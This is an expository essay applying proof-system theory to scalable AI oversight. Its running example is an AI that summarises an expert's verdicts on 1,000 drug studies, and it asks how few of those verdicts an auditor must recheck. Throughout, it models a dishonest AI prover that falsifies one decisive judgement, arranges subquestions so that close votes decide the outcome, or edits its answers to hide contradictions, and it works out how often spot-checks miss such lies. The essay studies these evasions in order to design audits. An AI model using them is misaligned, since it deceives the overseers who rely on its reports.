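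Fortnow shows that the PCP theorem fails too. His oracle is a list of strings, and the claim to be proved is that the list contains some string of a given length, say 100 bits. The string itself is a proof, because anyone who has it can ask the oracle whether it is on the list. Suppose a verifier reads only ten bits of the proof and runs for 100 steps. For any fixed sequence of coin tosses, those ten bits can take 1,024 values, so across all possible proofs the verifier could ask about at most roughly 100,000 strings. There are 2 to the power 100 strings of that length, so there is some string x that the verifier almost never asks about, whatever the proof. A proof that convinces the verifier when x is on the list therefore convinces it almost as often when the list contains no string of that length.

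The general version lets the verifier toss polynomially many coins and read n^k bits of the proof for any fixed k, but the hidden string is always longer than that.

Researchers disagreed about which ingredient causes the failure. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani suspected local checkability, the fact that local checks are enough to confirm a computation. Fortnow argues that local checks still work if the checker can point to a passage in the record and have the oracle answer the question written there, however long it is. In decomposed evaluation, a reviewer can therefore still divide the work into local checks when some of them are human judgements, but loses the guarantee that a false verdict makes many of them fail.

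Fortnow attributes the failure to the algebra. As evidence, he shows that IP = PSPACE holds again for oracles that come with suitable polynomial extensions of their answers. Jutla, Patthak and Rudra, in *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, found that the gap-amplification part of the PCP proof does relativise, but they attribute this to how the verifier in their model consults the oracle. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a gap would survive with a human judge.

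Fortnow's oracle is purpose-built, but Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) show in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that such failures are typical. If coin tosses decide every answer of the oracle, then IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1. Their proof uses a parity problem, in which the verifier has to determine whether the number of n-bit strings on the oracle's list is odd. Flipping the oracle's answer on a single string changes the parity. There are 2 to the power n strings, and a polynomial-time verifier can ask about only a tiny share of them. So for nearly every oracle there is a string that the verifier is unlikely to ask about, and the prover can lie about that one.

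The same paper contains a single-prover protocol that works for every oracle, and it amounts to random spot-checking. Suppose that a computation has 1,024 steps. The verifier asks the prover for the state of the computation halfway through, tosses a coin to choose one of the halves, asks for the midpoint of that half, and so on. After ten tosses a single step is left, and the verifier checks it, consulting the oracle if necessary. If the final result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error at every stage, but the coin may choose the other half each time. The guaranteed chance of catching the error is 1 in 1,024. To raise it to 95%, the verifier would need about 3,000 runs, which is more work than reading the whole record. (A debate has an opponent choose the half in place of the coin.)

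### One changed answer

These results leave open whether cryptography could help. Many practical systems use an argument, a proof system that is secure only against cheating provers with realistic computing power, who can't break codes or forge signatures. An argument is succinct if checking it takes far less work than the computation itself. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that this relaxation does not help for computations in general. As *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) states the result, no succinct argument for arbitrary oracle-aided computations lets the verifier make only a sublinear number of oracle calls, meaning a number that shrinks to a negligible share of the computation's calls as the computation grows. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover without limit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and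 Yıldız, 2026) adds that the result concerns a random oracle.

In the drug review, suppose that all 1,000 studies are sound and that an honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least c. The verifier shows the expert at most q of the studies, so the chance that the expert sees a given study, averaged over all the studies, is at most q/1,000. At least one study, say study 412, therefore has a chance no higher than that.

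Now imagine another expert, who has the same 1,000 texts and agrees with the first expert about 999 of them but considers study 412 flawed. With this expert as the standard, the claim that all the studies are sound is false. A dishonest prover enters "sound" for study 412 and does everything else honestly. The judgements, the running verdicts, the polynomial tables and the replies to any further questions are exactly those that the honest prover would have sent in the first case. The verifier can tell the difference only by asking about study 412, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least c − q/1,000. If false claims are to pass with probability at most s, then

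$$q \ge 1000\,(c-s).$$

A verifier that always accepts true claims and catches 95% of false ones has c = 1 and s = 0.05, so it needs 950 judgements from the expert. Plain random sampling, with no encoding, needed the same number in the first section, so a single prover cannot improve on it for a claim that one judgement can overturn. Even a verifier that accepts true claims two-thirds of the time and false ones a third of the time needs 334 judgements.

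The polynomial encoding can't catch a dishonest prover that correctly encodes the wrong list. Cryptography doesn't help either, because the prover can cheat without breaking it. The prover runs the honest procedure with one answer altered, which takes no more computing power than running it honestly.

If the expert signs each judgement digitally with a secret key, the prover can't alter the entry for study 412 without forging a signature. Goldwasser and Kalai show that the verifier then needs no oracle queries, even when a single answer can decide the outcome. Chiesa and colleagues independently obtain a similar result that also keeps the underlying data private. A database or a laboratory produces its answers anyway, so signing them adds little work. In the drug review, however, the expert must first read all 1,000 studies and sign a judgement on each. This saves later auditors a great deal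 of time but doesn't reduce the first expert's work, and everyone has to trust the expert to sign only genuine judgements.

### Is an expert anything like a random oracle?

The argument requires two possible experts who read the same studies and disagree about just one of them, and the verifier must be able to tell which expert it is dealing with only by asking about that study. A random oracle always meets this condition, since its answers to 999 questions give no information about its answer to the last one.

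Human experts' judgements are more predictable than random bits. If an expert has rejected thirty studies for lack of blinding, the verifier can make a good guess about the next unblinded study. Real measurements also have patterns. Chiesa and colleagues illustrate their impossibility result, which concerns privacy, with a table that has one row for each possible drug molecule and one column for each laboratory test. They note that the proof treats the test outcomes as independent random bits, whereas a chemist would expect similar molecules to behave similarly.

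Researchers have also read too much into random oracles before. In 1981 Bennett and Gill proposed that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds when there is no oracle. The idea had considerable appeal until IP = PSPACE was proved without an oracle, while Chang and colleagues proved that the equality is false for almost all oracles. Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed the proposal, because a random oracle contains an enormous amount of information and one can design a problem specifically to exploit it.

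The impossibility result is therefore a worst-case result, ruling out a single-prover method that substantially reduces the number of human judgements for every decision rule and every possible judge. A method could still exist for a particular kind of judge, but its proposer would have to specify what such judges' answers have in common and show that real experts' answers share that property.

Learnability is the most natural candidate for a property that would let the theorem apply again. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, explain that if a verifier could learn an oracle from a few queries, it could replace each further query with a program that imitates the oracle. The program can be written as a circuit, so the known PCP constructions would apply. In the drug review, the verifier would train a model on a few dozen of the expert's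 judgements, and the prover would then show that the verdict follows from the model's judgements on all 1,000 studies.

The resulting guarantee applies to the model's output, not the expert's judgement. If the model agrees with the expert 99% of the time, it will be wrong about roughly ten of the studies, and under the strict rule one such error is enough to flip the verdict. High average accuracy also offers little protection if a dishonest prover can influence which studies are in the review, because the prover can favour the kind the model misjudges. The model must come from someone other than the prover. This rules out the AI that amplification trains, because that AI is the system being audited.

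Other kinds of structure may not be enough. Chiesa and Liu studied random oracles with a rigid internal structure, including some whose answers all lie on a polynomial of low degree. For computations in which the prover supplies extra information, such as a colouring or a formal proof, the verifier still can't read substantially less than in an ordinary check. Yet Chen and colleagues use low-degree structure to verify other computations with a single oracle query, provided soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. They describe this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, so the theorem an auditor would most like to have doesn't exist yet. The other assumptions in use, such as a robust computation or an honest opponent, don't require the judge's answers to have this kind of structure.

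One difficulty is that people, unlike an oracle, may give different answers to the same question. An expert might call study 412 sound on Monday and flawed on Thursday, and then there is no fixed answer for a proof to be about.

Researchers can test whether experts are predictable enough. They could train a model on an expert's judgements, then pay someone or use another AI to search for studies on which the model and the expert disagree. The useful figure is how often they disagree on the studies found this way, because a dishonest prover would choose studies in the same way. Disagreements are most likely on borderline studies. If two competent reviewers can read study 412 and reach opposite conclusions, both of the experts in the argument above could exist, and the lower bound applies in full to that study.

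## When is random spot-checking sound without an encoding?

Random spot-checking works without an encoding when a false verdict requires a substantial share of wrong judgements. The lower bound for the drug review relied on a rule that let one judgement, on study 412, decide the outcome. Suppose instead that a false verdict requires 200 wrong judgements out of 1,000. The prover then has to leave all 200 in the record to get a false verdict, and 60 random checks will almost certainly find at least one of them.

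Chen and colleagues build several single-prover proof systems on this idea. The expert only has to answer ordinary questions about actual studies, and never has to judge a study that is seven parts randomised. But the computation has to be robust, meaning that it "tolerates small amounts of incorrect information", as Chen and colleagues put it in a summary for non-specialists.

They consider this a natural assumption, because people make mistakes anyway and a verdict that a few mistakes can overturn doesn't mean much. This is a good reason to want robust evaluations, but it doesn't show that existing ones are robust. In their own opening example, every passage of a legal contract has to be correct, so one wrong judgement about a passage can make a bad contract pass.

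### What counts as a small number of errors?

Suppose that a computation C consults the oracle ℓ times on an input x, and let Q be the true record of its questions and the oracle's answers. Another record is ε-close to Q if it differs from Q in at most εℓ entries. In the drug review, the list of studies fixes in advance which 1,000 questions are asked, so the questions are non-adaptive.

Counting differences this way is misleading when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the AI first asks the expert whether the new drug resembles an older one that damaged the heart. If the answer is "yes", it then asks about 500 heart studies, and if "no", about 500 liver studies. The true answer is "yes", but a dishonest AI writes "no" and then records the expert's true opinion of all 500 liver studies. Every entry differs from the true record, but an expert who rechecks the answers will find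 that only the first is wrong.

Chen and colleagues therefore define closeness level by level. Questions on the first level depend only on the input, questions on the second level may also depend on first-level answers, and so on up to level d. To construct a close record, we start with the true entries of the first level and alter some of them. We then run the computation forward from the altered entries to find the next level's questions, fill in the oracle's true answers, alter some of those, and continue to the next level. The result is ε-close to Q if we make at most εℓ alterations across all levels. The liver record needs one alteration among 501 entries, so it is very close to the true record by this measure.

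The computation is ε-robust if, for every input x,

$$C_{Q'}(x) = C^{O}(x) \quad \text{for every } Q' \text{ that is } \varepsilon\text{-close to } Q.$$

The left-hand side is the computation's output when it takes its answers from the record Q′, and the right-hand side is its output with the real oracle O. The definition is only restrictive when ε is at least 1/ℓ, so that at least one answer can be altered. Below that, it allows no alterations and every computation satisfies it.

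Goldwasser and Kalai use a weaker condition, which concerns a single input and only false claims. If the claim is false, every record that follows the computation's rules and still ends in "accept" must contain wrong answers to at least a fraction ε of its questions. Under the rule "reject if any study is flawed", a review of 1,000 studies with 200 flawed ones meets this condition with ε = 20%, because the prover has to lie about all 200. If only one study is flawed, ε is 0.1%. The verifier doesn't have to check that the condition holds, but the guarantee applies only if it does, and an auditor who doesn't know how many studies are flawed can't tell whether it does.

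### Random checks for the answers, a proof for the combining

A prover can reach a false verdict by recording wrong answers or by combining correct answers wrongly. A more robust combining rule increases the number of wrong answers the prover needs, but not the number of faulty combining steps. In the tree from the first section, one faulty combining step reversed the verdict, and it would still do so under a more robust rule.

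Chen and colleagues therefore use random checks for the oracle's answers and a separate proof to show that the computation, given those answers, sends the oracle the recorded questions and reaches the claimed verdict. This proof can use the algebra behind the PCP theorem because, once the answers are written down as data, the computation can run on them without an oracle.

In many audits, a computer could repeat the combining step instead of relying on a separate proof. This takes a fraction of a second if the judgements fill a table and the rule is a program. The AI hands over the whole record, a computer reruns the program on the recorded answers, and the expert rechecks a random sample of those answers. If the verdict is false and the program ran correctly, then by the definitions more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so about 3/ε checks are enough to catch a wrong answer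 with 95% probability, however many levels of questions there are.

Chen and colleagues also want a verifier that doesn't have to read the whole record, even by computer, and most of the techniques in their paper serve that purpose. Avoiding a full read would matter for enormous records, but in AI oversight human judgements are usually scarcer than computing time.

### Checking a record that nobody has read

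The main tool is the interactive proof of proximity, which Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson introduced in 2013. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a long list has some property, and the verifier reads only a few entries. The verifier must accept a list that has the property and must nearly always reject one that differs from every such list in at least a fraction ε of its entries. It may accept or reject a list that lacks the property but is closer than that to one that has it.

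That last allowance is a serious weakness for an ordinary computation, because a list with a small fraction of wrong entries may lead to the opposite verdict, but it does no harm if the computation is robust. Let the list be the true record Q, and let the property be "the computation accepts when it uses these answers". If the true verdict is "reject", robustness guarantees that every accepting list differs from Q in more than a fraction ε of its entries. The decision rule thus provides the distance that an encoding creates in a probabilistically checkable proof.

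When the questions are non-adaptive, the protocol has three steps:

1. The prover and the verifier carry out the proof of proximity. At the end, the verifier has a list of about 1/ε positions that it needs to read.
2. The prover sends the questions and answers at those positions. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The prover gives an ordinary interactive proof that the computation really asks those questions at those positions.

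Without the third step, a dishonest prover could replace the question about study 412 with an easy one about study 7 and answer it correctly. Adding this step ensures that the entries that pass are the true ones, except with small probability. The prover cannot influence the true record because the input and the oracle determine it.

With two levels of questions, a second-level question is harder for the verifier to confirm, because it depends on first-level answers that the verifier hasn't read. A second proof of proximity can show only that the question follows from some list of answers close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and the prover could pick whichever suits the positions the verifier wants to see.

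Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a checksum for each level at the start. The checksum is a string computed from the list, long enough that no two lists within the permitted distance of the true one have the same checksum. Each proof of proximity must also show that the list matches its checksum, so the prover can use only one list. The verifier works backwards from the last level to the first, where the questions depend only on the input and an ordinary interactive proof is enough.

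Each level can introduce some error, so the protocol divides the total error allowance ε among the d levels and must check more closely. Ignoring slowly growing factors, ten levels require about ten times as many oracle queries as one.

| Kind of proof | Oracle queries needed | Which provers it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive questions | about 1/ε | any prover |
| d levels of adaptive questions | about d/ε | any prover |
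| Adaptive questions, with cryptography | about 1/ε | provers with realistic computing power |

In the two versions without cryptography, the messages between prover and verifier get longer as the computation gets more robust, because their length grows with εℓ times the depth of the combining circuit. With 1,000 judgements, ε = 20% and a depth of ten, the minimum for combining 1,000 inputs two at a time, this product is already 2,000, more than the number of entries in the record. A verifier can shorten the messages by treating the computation as less robust than it is, but it then has to query the oracle more often.

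In the cryptographic version, the prover first sends a short commitment to one complete record. The prover then uses Kilian's protocol, which relies on a probabilistically checkable proof, to show that the committed record leads to the claimed verdict. The verifier requests 2/ε random entries and checks them with the oracle. For ε = 5%, the verifier makes 40 checks, and if more than 5% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 40 checks miss them is less than 13%. The number of levels doesn't matter, because the commitment covers all of them.

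Goldwasser and Kalai remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. Their verifier chooses the random positions during setup and hides them in a secret key. The prover later sends one short proof from which the verifier can recover the entries at those positions. The number of checks is about λ/ε, where λ also sets the strength of the cryptography. With the usual λ = 128 and ε = 5%, this is 2,560 checks, which is too many for a review of 1,000 studies but could be reasonable for a record with millions of entries.

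The spot-checked positions must stay secret. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that a deterministic public check fails even for a simple majority vote if its public parameters are much shorter than the input and it queries the oracle on only a negligible share of the votes.

Amplification trees raise another problem because their final size isn't known in advance. If the verifier draws positions from a maximum of a million and the record has 1,000 entries, only about one draw in a thousand lands inside the record. Goldwasser and Kalai solve this by preparing separate samples for maximum lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The verifier uses the sample for the smallest maximum that covers the record, so each draw has at least a 50% chance of landing inside it.

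### Votes with a clear margin

None of these theorems shows that a particular evaluation is robust. Its robustness depends on its decision rule and the answers. The calculations for the drug review and for trees below follow from the definitions.

If the rule is "accept if more than half of the studies are sound" and only 300 of the 1,000 are, the prover has to mark at least 201 flawed studies as sound to reach "accept". Fourteen random checks find at least one of these 95% of the time, and 60 checks miss them all about once in 700,000 audits. If 499 studies are sound, however, two false judgements are enough, and 60 checks miss both 89% of the time.

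Goldwasser and Kalai give a similar example with a wide margin. If the votes are either all 1s or at most one-eighth 1s, the majority is 1/4-robust. Changing a quarter of the votes leaves at least three-quarters 1s in the first case and at most three-eighths in the second.

An auditor can choose the sample size from the number of studies the AI reports as sound, without assuming anything about the true number. Suppose the AI reports 700, and the auditor only wants to conclude that more than half are sound. This conclusion can be false only if at least 200 of the AI's judgements are wrong, so the same 14 checks are enough. If the AI reports 520, the margin is only 20 studies, so 20 wrong judgements could make the conclusion false and the auditor needs 149 checks.

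The rule "reject if any study is flawed" leaves no margin, and neither does the contract example. Sixty clean checks would support the weaker conclusion that at least 95% of the studies are sound, because that conclusion can be false only if at least 51 judgements are wrong. This may be enough for some reviews, but not for a contract that might contain a ruinous clause.

Weighted scores also have a margin, but uniform sampling may not make good use of it. Suppose an AI agent scores 60% on a grading tree like the one in PaperBench, the pass mark is 50%, and each bottom-level requirement is either met or not met. If one requirement carries 12% of the total weight, a single wrong judgement can cause a false pass. The auditor can fix this by choosing requirements with probability proportional to their weight. The wrong judgements behind a false pass must together carry more than 10% of the weight,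 so each check has more than a 10% chance of finding one, and 29 checks are enough for a 95% chance of catching a false pass.

A robust verdict can rest on intermediate results that aren't robust, as Goldwasser and Kalai point out for proofs that the prover updates step by step. In the drug review, the statement "412 of the first 700 studies are sound" is false if just one of those judgements is wrong. An auditor whose sample confirms the majority verdict hasn't confirmed the tally, and shouldn't report the tally with the same confidence.

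### Majorities of majorities

Suppose that the AI divides the studies into groups of three and takes a majority vote in each group, then divides the results into threes and votes again, until one verdict remains. With h rounds of voting, the tree has 3^h studies at the bottom. If all of them are flawed, a prover who wants the verdict "sound" must reverse two of the three results just below the top, two of the three below each of those, and so on. This takes 2^h false judgements, a fraction

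$$\frac{2^h}{3^h} = \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^h.$$

| Rounds of voting | Studies | False judgements needed | Share of all judgements | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 29.6% | 9 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 8.8% | 33 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 1.7% | 172 |

Each extra round triples the number of studies but increases the number of checks by only about half, so sampling saves more and more work. But a prover needs far fewer false judgements to reverse the tree's result than to reverse a single vote among the same studies. Reversing a unanimous vote of 729 takes 365 false judgements, and five random checks would find at least one of them about 97% of the time. The tree takes fewer because the prover only has to win some of the groups and can put all its errors there.

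The figures in the table also depend on the studies being unanimous. Suppose that the 64 positions a prover would have attacked in the six-round tree contain the only flawed studies. The correct verdict is then "flawed", although 665 of the 729 studies (91%) are sound. Every vote on the path from any of these 64 studies to the top is split two to one, so calling one of them sound reverses the verdict. Sixty random checks miss that error about 92% of the time. Even 91% agreement among the judgements is therefore little evidence that the verdict is robust, unless the evaluator also looks at where the disagreements are.

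To measure this properly, Goldwasser and Kalai's proof gives each possible state of the computation a value, the smallest number of wrong answers with which a record could reach it. This value starts at zero, a correct step can't increase it, and a wrong answer increases it by at most one. If a false verdict has the value 64, any record that ends there must contain at least 64 wrong answers. Their verifier doesn't calculate these values, and for a general computation, the method they describe for calculating them takes time exponential in the memory used.

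For a tree of majority votes, a similar calculation is easy. Reversing a single judgement takes one error. If three results agree, reversing their majority takes as many errors as reversing the two that need the fewest. If they are split two to one, it takes as many as reversing whichever of the agreeing two needs fewer. Working up from the bottom, a computer can almost immediately find the smallest number of errors that would reverse the final verdict, even with 59,049 studies.

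### A judgement at the top

In Christiano and colleagues' amplification trees, a person combines the sub-answers by thinking about them. In the transit example, no formula connects the findings about usefulness, cost and risks to a choice between the two designs, so the final step is itself an oracle call. The separate proof can show that the right sub-answers reached the right place, but not that the conclusion follows from them.

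A six-round tree with a judgement in place of every majority vote has 729 judgements at the bottom and 364 above them, 1,093 in all. A dishonest AI can answer honestly everywhere below the top and write a false conclusion there. That one wrong answer decides the verdict, so the tree isn't robust, and a uniform sample of 96 judgements misses the error about 91% of the time.

One remedy is to check the top judgement every time, which takes only one check. Whether this restores robustness depends on how the person at the top uses the three answers below. If changing any one of them would change the conclusion, a single error on the next level down is enough to produce a false verdict, so the auditor has to check all three of those as well. If the same is true on every level, the auditor has to check the whole tree.

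Now suppose that every judge would change their answer only if at least two of the three answers below changed, and that all the bottom-level answers should agree. A single error at the top is enough to reverse the verdict, but it takes two errors on the next level, four on the one below, and so on. Each step down halves the effect of an error and triples the number of places where it could be. To keep the same chance of detection, the auditor should therefore make 1.5 times as many checks on each level as on the one above. Checking all four judgements on the top two levels, then making 7, 11, 16, 23 and 35 random draws on the levels below, detects any false verdict with at least 95% probability, even if the prover spreads its errors over several levels. This takes 96 checks, the same number as in the uniform sample that usually failed.

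### What would an evaluator have to measure?

To claim that a real tree is robust, an evaluator needs a lower limit on the number of wrong judgements behind any false verdict. This limit is easiest to get when the questions don't depend on earlier answers and a program combines the answers. The evaluator can then calculate how many entries in the AI's record would have to change to produce a different verdict, without knowing the true answers. If at least 42 would have to change, a false verdict means that at least 42 entries are wrong, because the true record gives a different verdict and so must differ from the AI's in at least that many places.

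When later questions depend on earlier answers, the evaluator has to change an answer, let the AI continue from there, and see whether the verdict changes, because the record doesn't contain the questions the AI would have asked after a different answer. Changing answers at random would be a poor test. In the ten-round tree of majority votes with unanimous studies, reversing each judgement with a probability of 40% gives a wrong verdict less than one time in a billion, because the votes cancel out scattered errors. But a prover who chooses which judgements to reverse can change the verdict by reversing only 1.7% of them.

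The evaluator should instead have a person or another AI search for the smallest set of changed answers that reverses the verdict. Any such set puts an upper limit on the tree's robustness. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the tree is robust, since a better search might succeed. A firm lower limit has to come from the decision rule, as it does for a vote or a weighted score.

When people combine the sub-answers, the evaluator also has to measure how often changing a sub-answer changes their conclusion. The evaluator can do this by showing the judges on each level the same question with one sub-answer reversed. If their conclusion often changes, robustness will shrink quickly with every level, and the evaluator should either check the upper levels in full or replace the judgement with an explicit rule. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people or rephrasing the question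 to make tasks more robust, but they leave open how to turn this into a theory and which realistic oversight tasks are already robust.

They also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. In an amplification tree, however, the AI assistants may choose the subquestions themselves. A dishonest assistant can't change what an expert would say about a study, but it can group the studies so that the important votes are close, or split a question so that everything depends on one sub-answer. To use the theorem, an evaluator would have to decide how to split the question before the AI sees the material, or treat each choice of subquestions as another judgement and always check the choices near the top of the tree.

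## Can redundancy in natural language replace the encoding?

When one judgement decides the verdict, an evaluator might hope to add enough redundancy that a lie about that judgement shows up in many places. The polynomial encoding does this by making each of its 100,003 entries depend on all 1,000 judgements. Ordinary prose has no such entries, but the evaluator can make a record redundant in other ways, such as asking each question several times or having the AI write overlapping sub-answers and comparing them. Some oracles have their own algebraic extension, and a program can take over some of the judgements.

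### Five answers to every question

Chen and colleagues suggest the simplest method, which is to rephrase a question or put it to several people and take the majority answer. This works well against honest mistakes. If five reviewers judge each study and each errs independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5 \approx 0.86\%.$$

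Over 1,000 studies, this lowers the expected number of wrong judgements from 100 to about nine. If the verdict can tolerate up to 50 wrong judgements, honest mistakes would probably exceed that limit with one reviewer per study and almost certainly wouldn't with five. The strict rule, "reject if any study is flawed", requires more reviewers. For a 95% chance that all 1,000 majority judgements are right, the evaluator needs fifteen reviewers per study, or 15,000 judgements.

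Repetition helps much less against a dishonest prover. Chen and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from counting. Suppose the AI writes all 5,000 of the reviewers' answers into the record, and an auditor checks an entry by asking that reviewer again. All five reviewers of study 412 called it flawed, so the AI has to alter three answers to reverse their majority. The share of wrong entries, ε, is then 3/5,000, down from 1/1,000 with one answer per study. By the 3/ε rule, the auditor needs about 5,000 random checks for a 95% chance of catching the lie. An auditor who never draws the same entry twice needs about 3,160, compared with 950 when each study had a single answer. If the reviewers had split three to two, altering one answer would have been enough.

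Adding more reviewers doesn't change this. The AI still only has to alter just over half of the answers about one study, so ε falls towards 1/2,000 as the number of reviewers grows. Repetition reduces noise, but it doesn't create a gap, because each repeated answer depends only on the judgement it repeats and the lie affects only the few entries about study 412.

### Five reviewers, one misconception

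The 0.86% figure also depends on the reviewers erring independently. If one study in ten uses a statistical trick that fools every reviewer, each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time, but so is the majority, however many reviewers there are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates random errors from systematic ones. It models a human judge as a source of partly random answers. Asking the judge enough times can overcome the randomness, but systematic errors require some other protection.

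AI judges are cheaper to consult repeatedly than people, and researchers have measured how often their errors coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

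The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. For three leading models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56. At that level, adding more judges can never provide more evidence than about 1.8 independent ones (1/0.56).

This number describes how much the average error rate varies and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. But voting also did little to improve accuracy. The three leading models were individually right about 92% of the time. With independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. On a second set of comparisons, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge (71%).

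*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models tested gave the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing more accurate judges may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using models from several developers may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. Strong and weak models shared fewer errors, but on the main test the majority vote of a panel mixing the two was right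 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three strong models.

Human reviewers may be more independent than this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because the systems share weights, data and training processes. This is a reason to prefer five people to five copies of a model, although people who learned statistics from the same textbook also miss some of the same errors.

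Asking one model the same question again is weaker still. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models get larger, errors that vary from one answer to the next become rarer, but errors that a model repeats every time do not, and sometimes become more common. Disagreement between answers is still a useful warning. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), all four AI agents were more often correct on tasks where they behaved consistently across repeated runs, though partly because easy tasks produce both consistency and correct answers. An evaluator can use disagreement to decide which studies to reread, but a dishonest prover will make sure that the five recorded answers about study 412 agree.

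### Overlapping summaries

The AI could also write many overlapping summaries. If it writes 5,000, each listing its judgements on 20 studies, every study can appear in 100 summaries. If the AI wrongly calls study 412 sound every time, 100 of the 5,000 summaries contain an error. The share of faulty entries rises from 0.1% to 2%, which looks like the beginning of a gap.

An auditor who picks summaries at random needs to check about 150 of them for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Checking a summary means judging 20 studies, so 150 summaries require 3,000 judgements on about 950 different studies. That is as many studies as the auditor had to reread without summaries. Overlapping summaries don't reduce the reading, because someone still has to read study 412 to find the lie.

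Dinur's proof also bundles checks, but it can bring the extra work back down by encoding the long entries, because a computer evaluates the checks. A bundle of 20 human judgements still requires people to make all 20.

Overlaps are good for exposing contradictions, and a computer can look for these without human help. Complexity theorists call checking overlaps for contradictions an agreement test. *Agreement theorems for high dimensional expanders in the small soundness regime* (2023) describes how PCP constructions break a long proof into overlapping pieces and then test whether the pieces belong to one coherent proof. The natural test picks two overlapping pieces and checks that they match where they overlap. According to *Agreement testing theorems on layered set systems* (2019), the original reason for such tests was to combine many small proofs into a large one without knowing in advance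 whether they were consistent.

Mathematicians have proved that, for suitable collections of pieces, passing the test often enough implies that a single list matches most of the pieces. In the drug review, this would stop the AI from calling study 412 sound in some summaries and flawed in many others.

### Why a consistent lie passes

The story can still be false. If the AI calls study 412 sound in all 100 summaries, every comparison succeeds.

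Consistency is stronger evidence for a claim in Dinur's constraint graphs than it is between summaries, because Dinur's constraints express the claim itself. A false claim therefore has an unsat-value above zero, which repeated doubling can turn into a large gap. The constraints between summaries only require that the AI give the same judgement each time. A list that marks all 1,000 studies as sound satisfies all of these constraints, whatever the studies contain, so its unsat-value is zero and doubling cannot raise it.

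Better consistency rules connect different questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such rules for answers that nobody can grade directly. For example, an AI that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

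"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, on 200,000 random positions without pawns. Rotating or reflecting such a board doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Large contradictions were therefore too rare for a small random sample to find reliably. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

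Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. We can see that something is wrong without a legal expert deciding the case. But an AI that passes such a test may still be wrong about everything. Leela, for example, could misjudge a position and all its mirror images in the same way.

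The best argument for consistency checks is that a lie about the real world can require other lies. Suppose study 412 is flawed because the researchers dropped 60 patients from their analysis, and the trial's public registration and a follow-up paper both give the original number. To call the study sound, the AI may have to misreport those documents too, and an auditor might already know what they contain. If every decisive lie forced at least 50 wrong entries into a record of 1,000, the expert's 60 random checks would be enough.

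Someone would have to show this for every lie the AI could tell, because a dishonest AI will choose the one with the fewest consequences. An agreement theorem doesn't help, as it only shows that the entries fit one list. If the flaw in study 412 is a mistake in the choice of control group that no other document mentions, a false judgement contradicts nothing except the study itself.

An AI can also edit its answers to make them consistent. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that models gave different dates for the same event. It introduced methods for removing such conflicts, but no effective way to make answers both consistent and true. If the AI uses such a method before handing over its record, it may replace a correct date with a wrong one and remove the contradiction that would have alerted the auditor. Auditors should therefore ask for the AI's original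 answers.

### One question to a polynomial

One of Chen and colleagues' protocols catches a single wrong answer with one oracle query, even if the computation isn't robust at all. It requires an oracle that answers questions at every point of a finite field, with answers that lie on a low-degree polynomial.

Consider a computation that looks up 1,000 entries in a database with about a million. The prover constructs a polynomial G that passes through the addresses it looked up, so that G(1) is the first address, G(2) the second, and so on. It then constructs a polynomial F for the answers, with F(z) equal to the oracle's answer to G(z) at every point z. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation accepts when it uses these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and uses its one oracle query to check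 whether

$$F(u) = O(G(u)).$$

If the prover has falsified even one answer, the two sides are different polynomials, and by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma they differ at almost every point. In a field with 2^128 elements, the check misses the falsification with probability below 1 in 10^34, unless the prover can break the cryptography.

The database works because every finite table has a polynomial extension. Chen and colleagues give the web as an example of a database one could treat this way. But u is a random point, so G(u) is almost certainly not the address of a real entry, and the oracle's answer there is a weighted sum of all the entries. An ordinary search engine can't supply this sum, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy who has a complete copy of the database and is willing to compute it.

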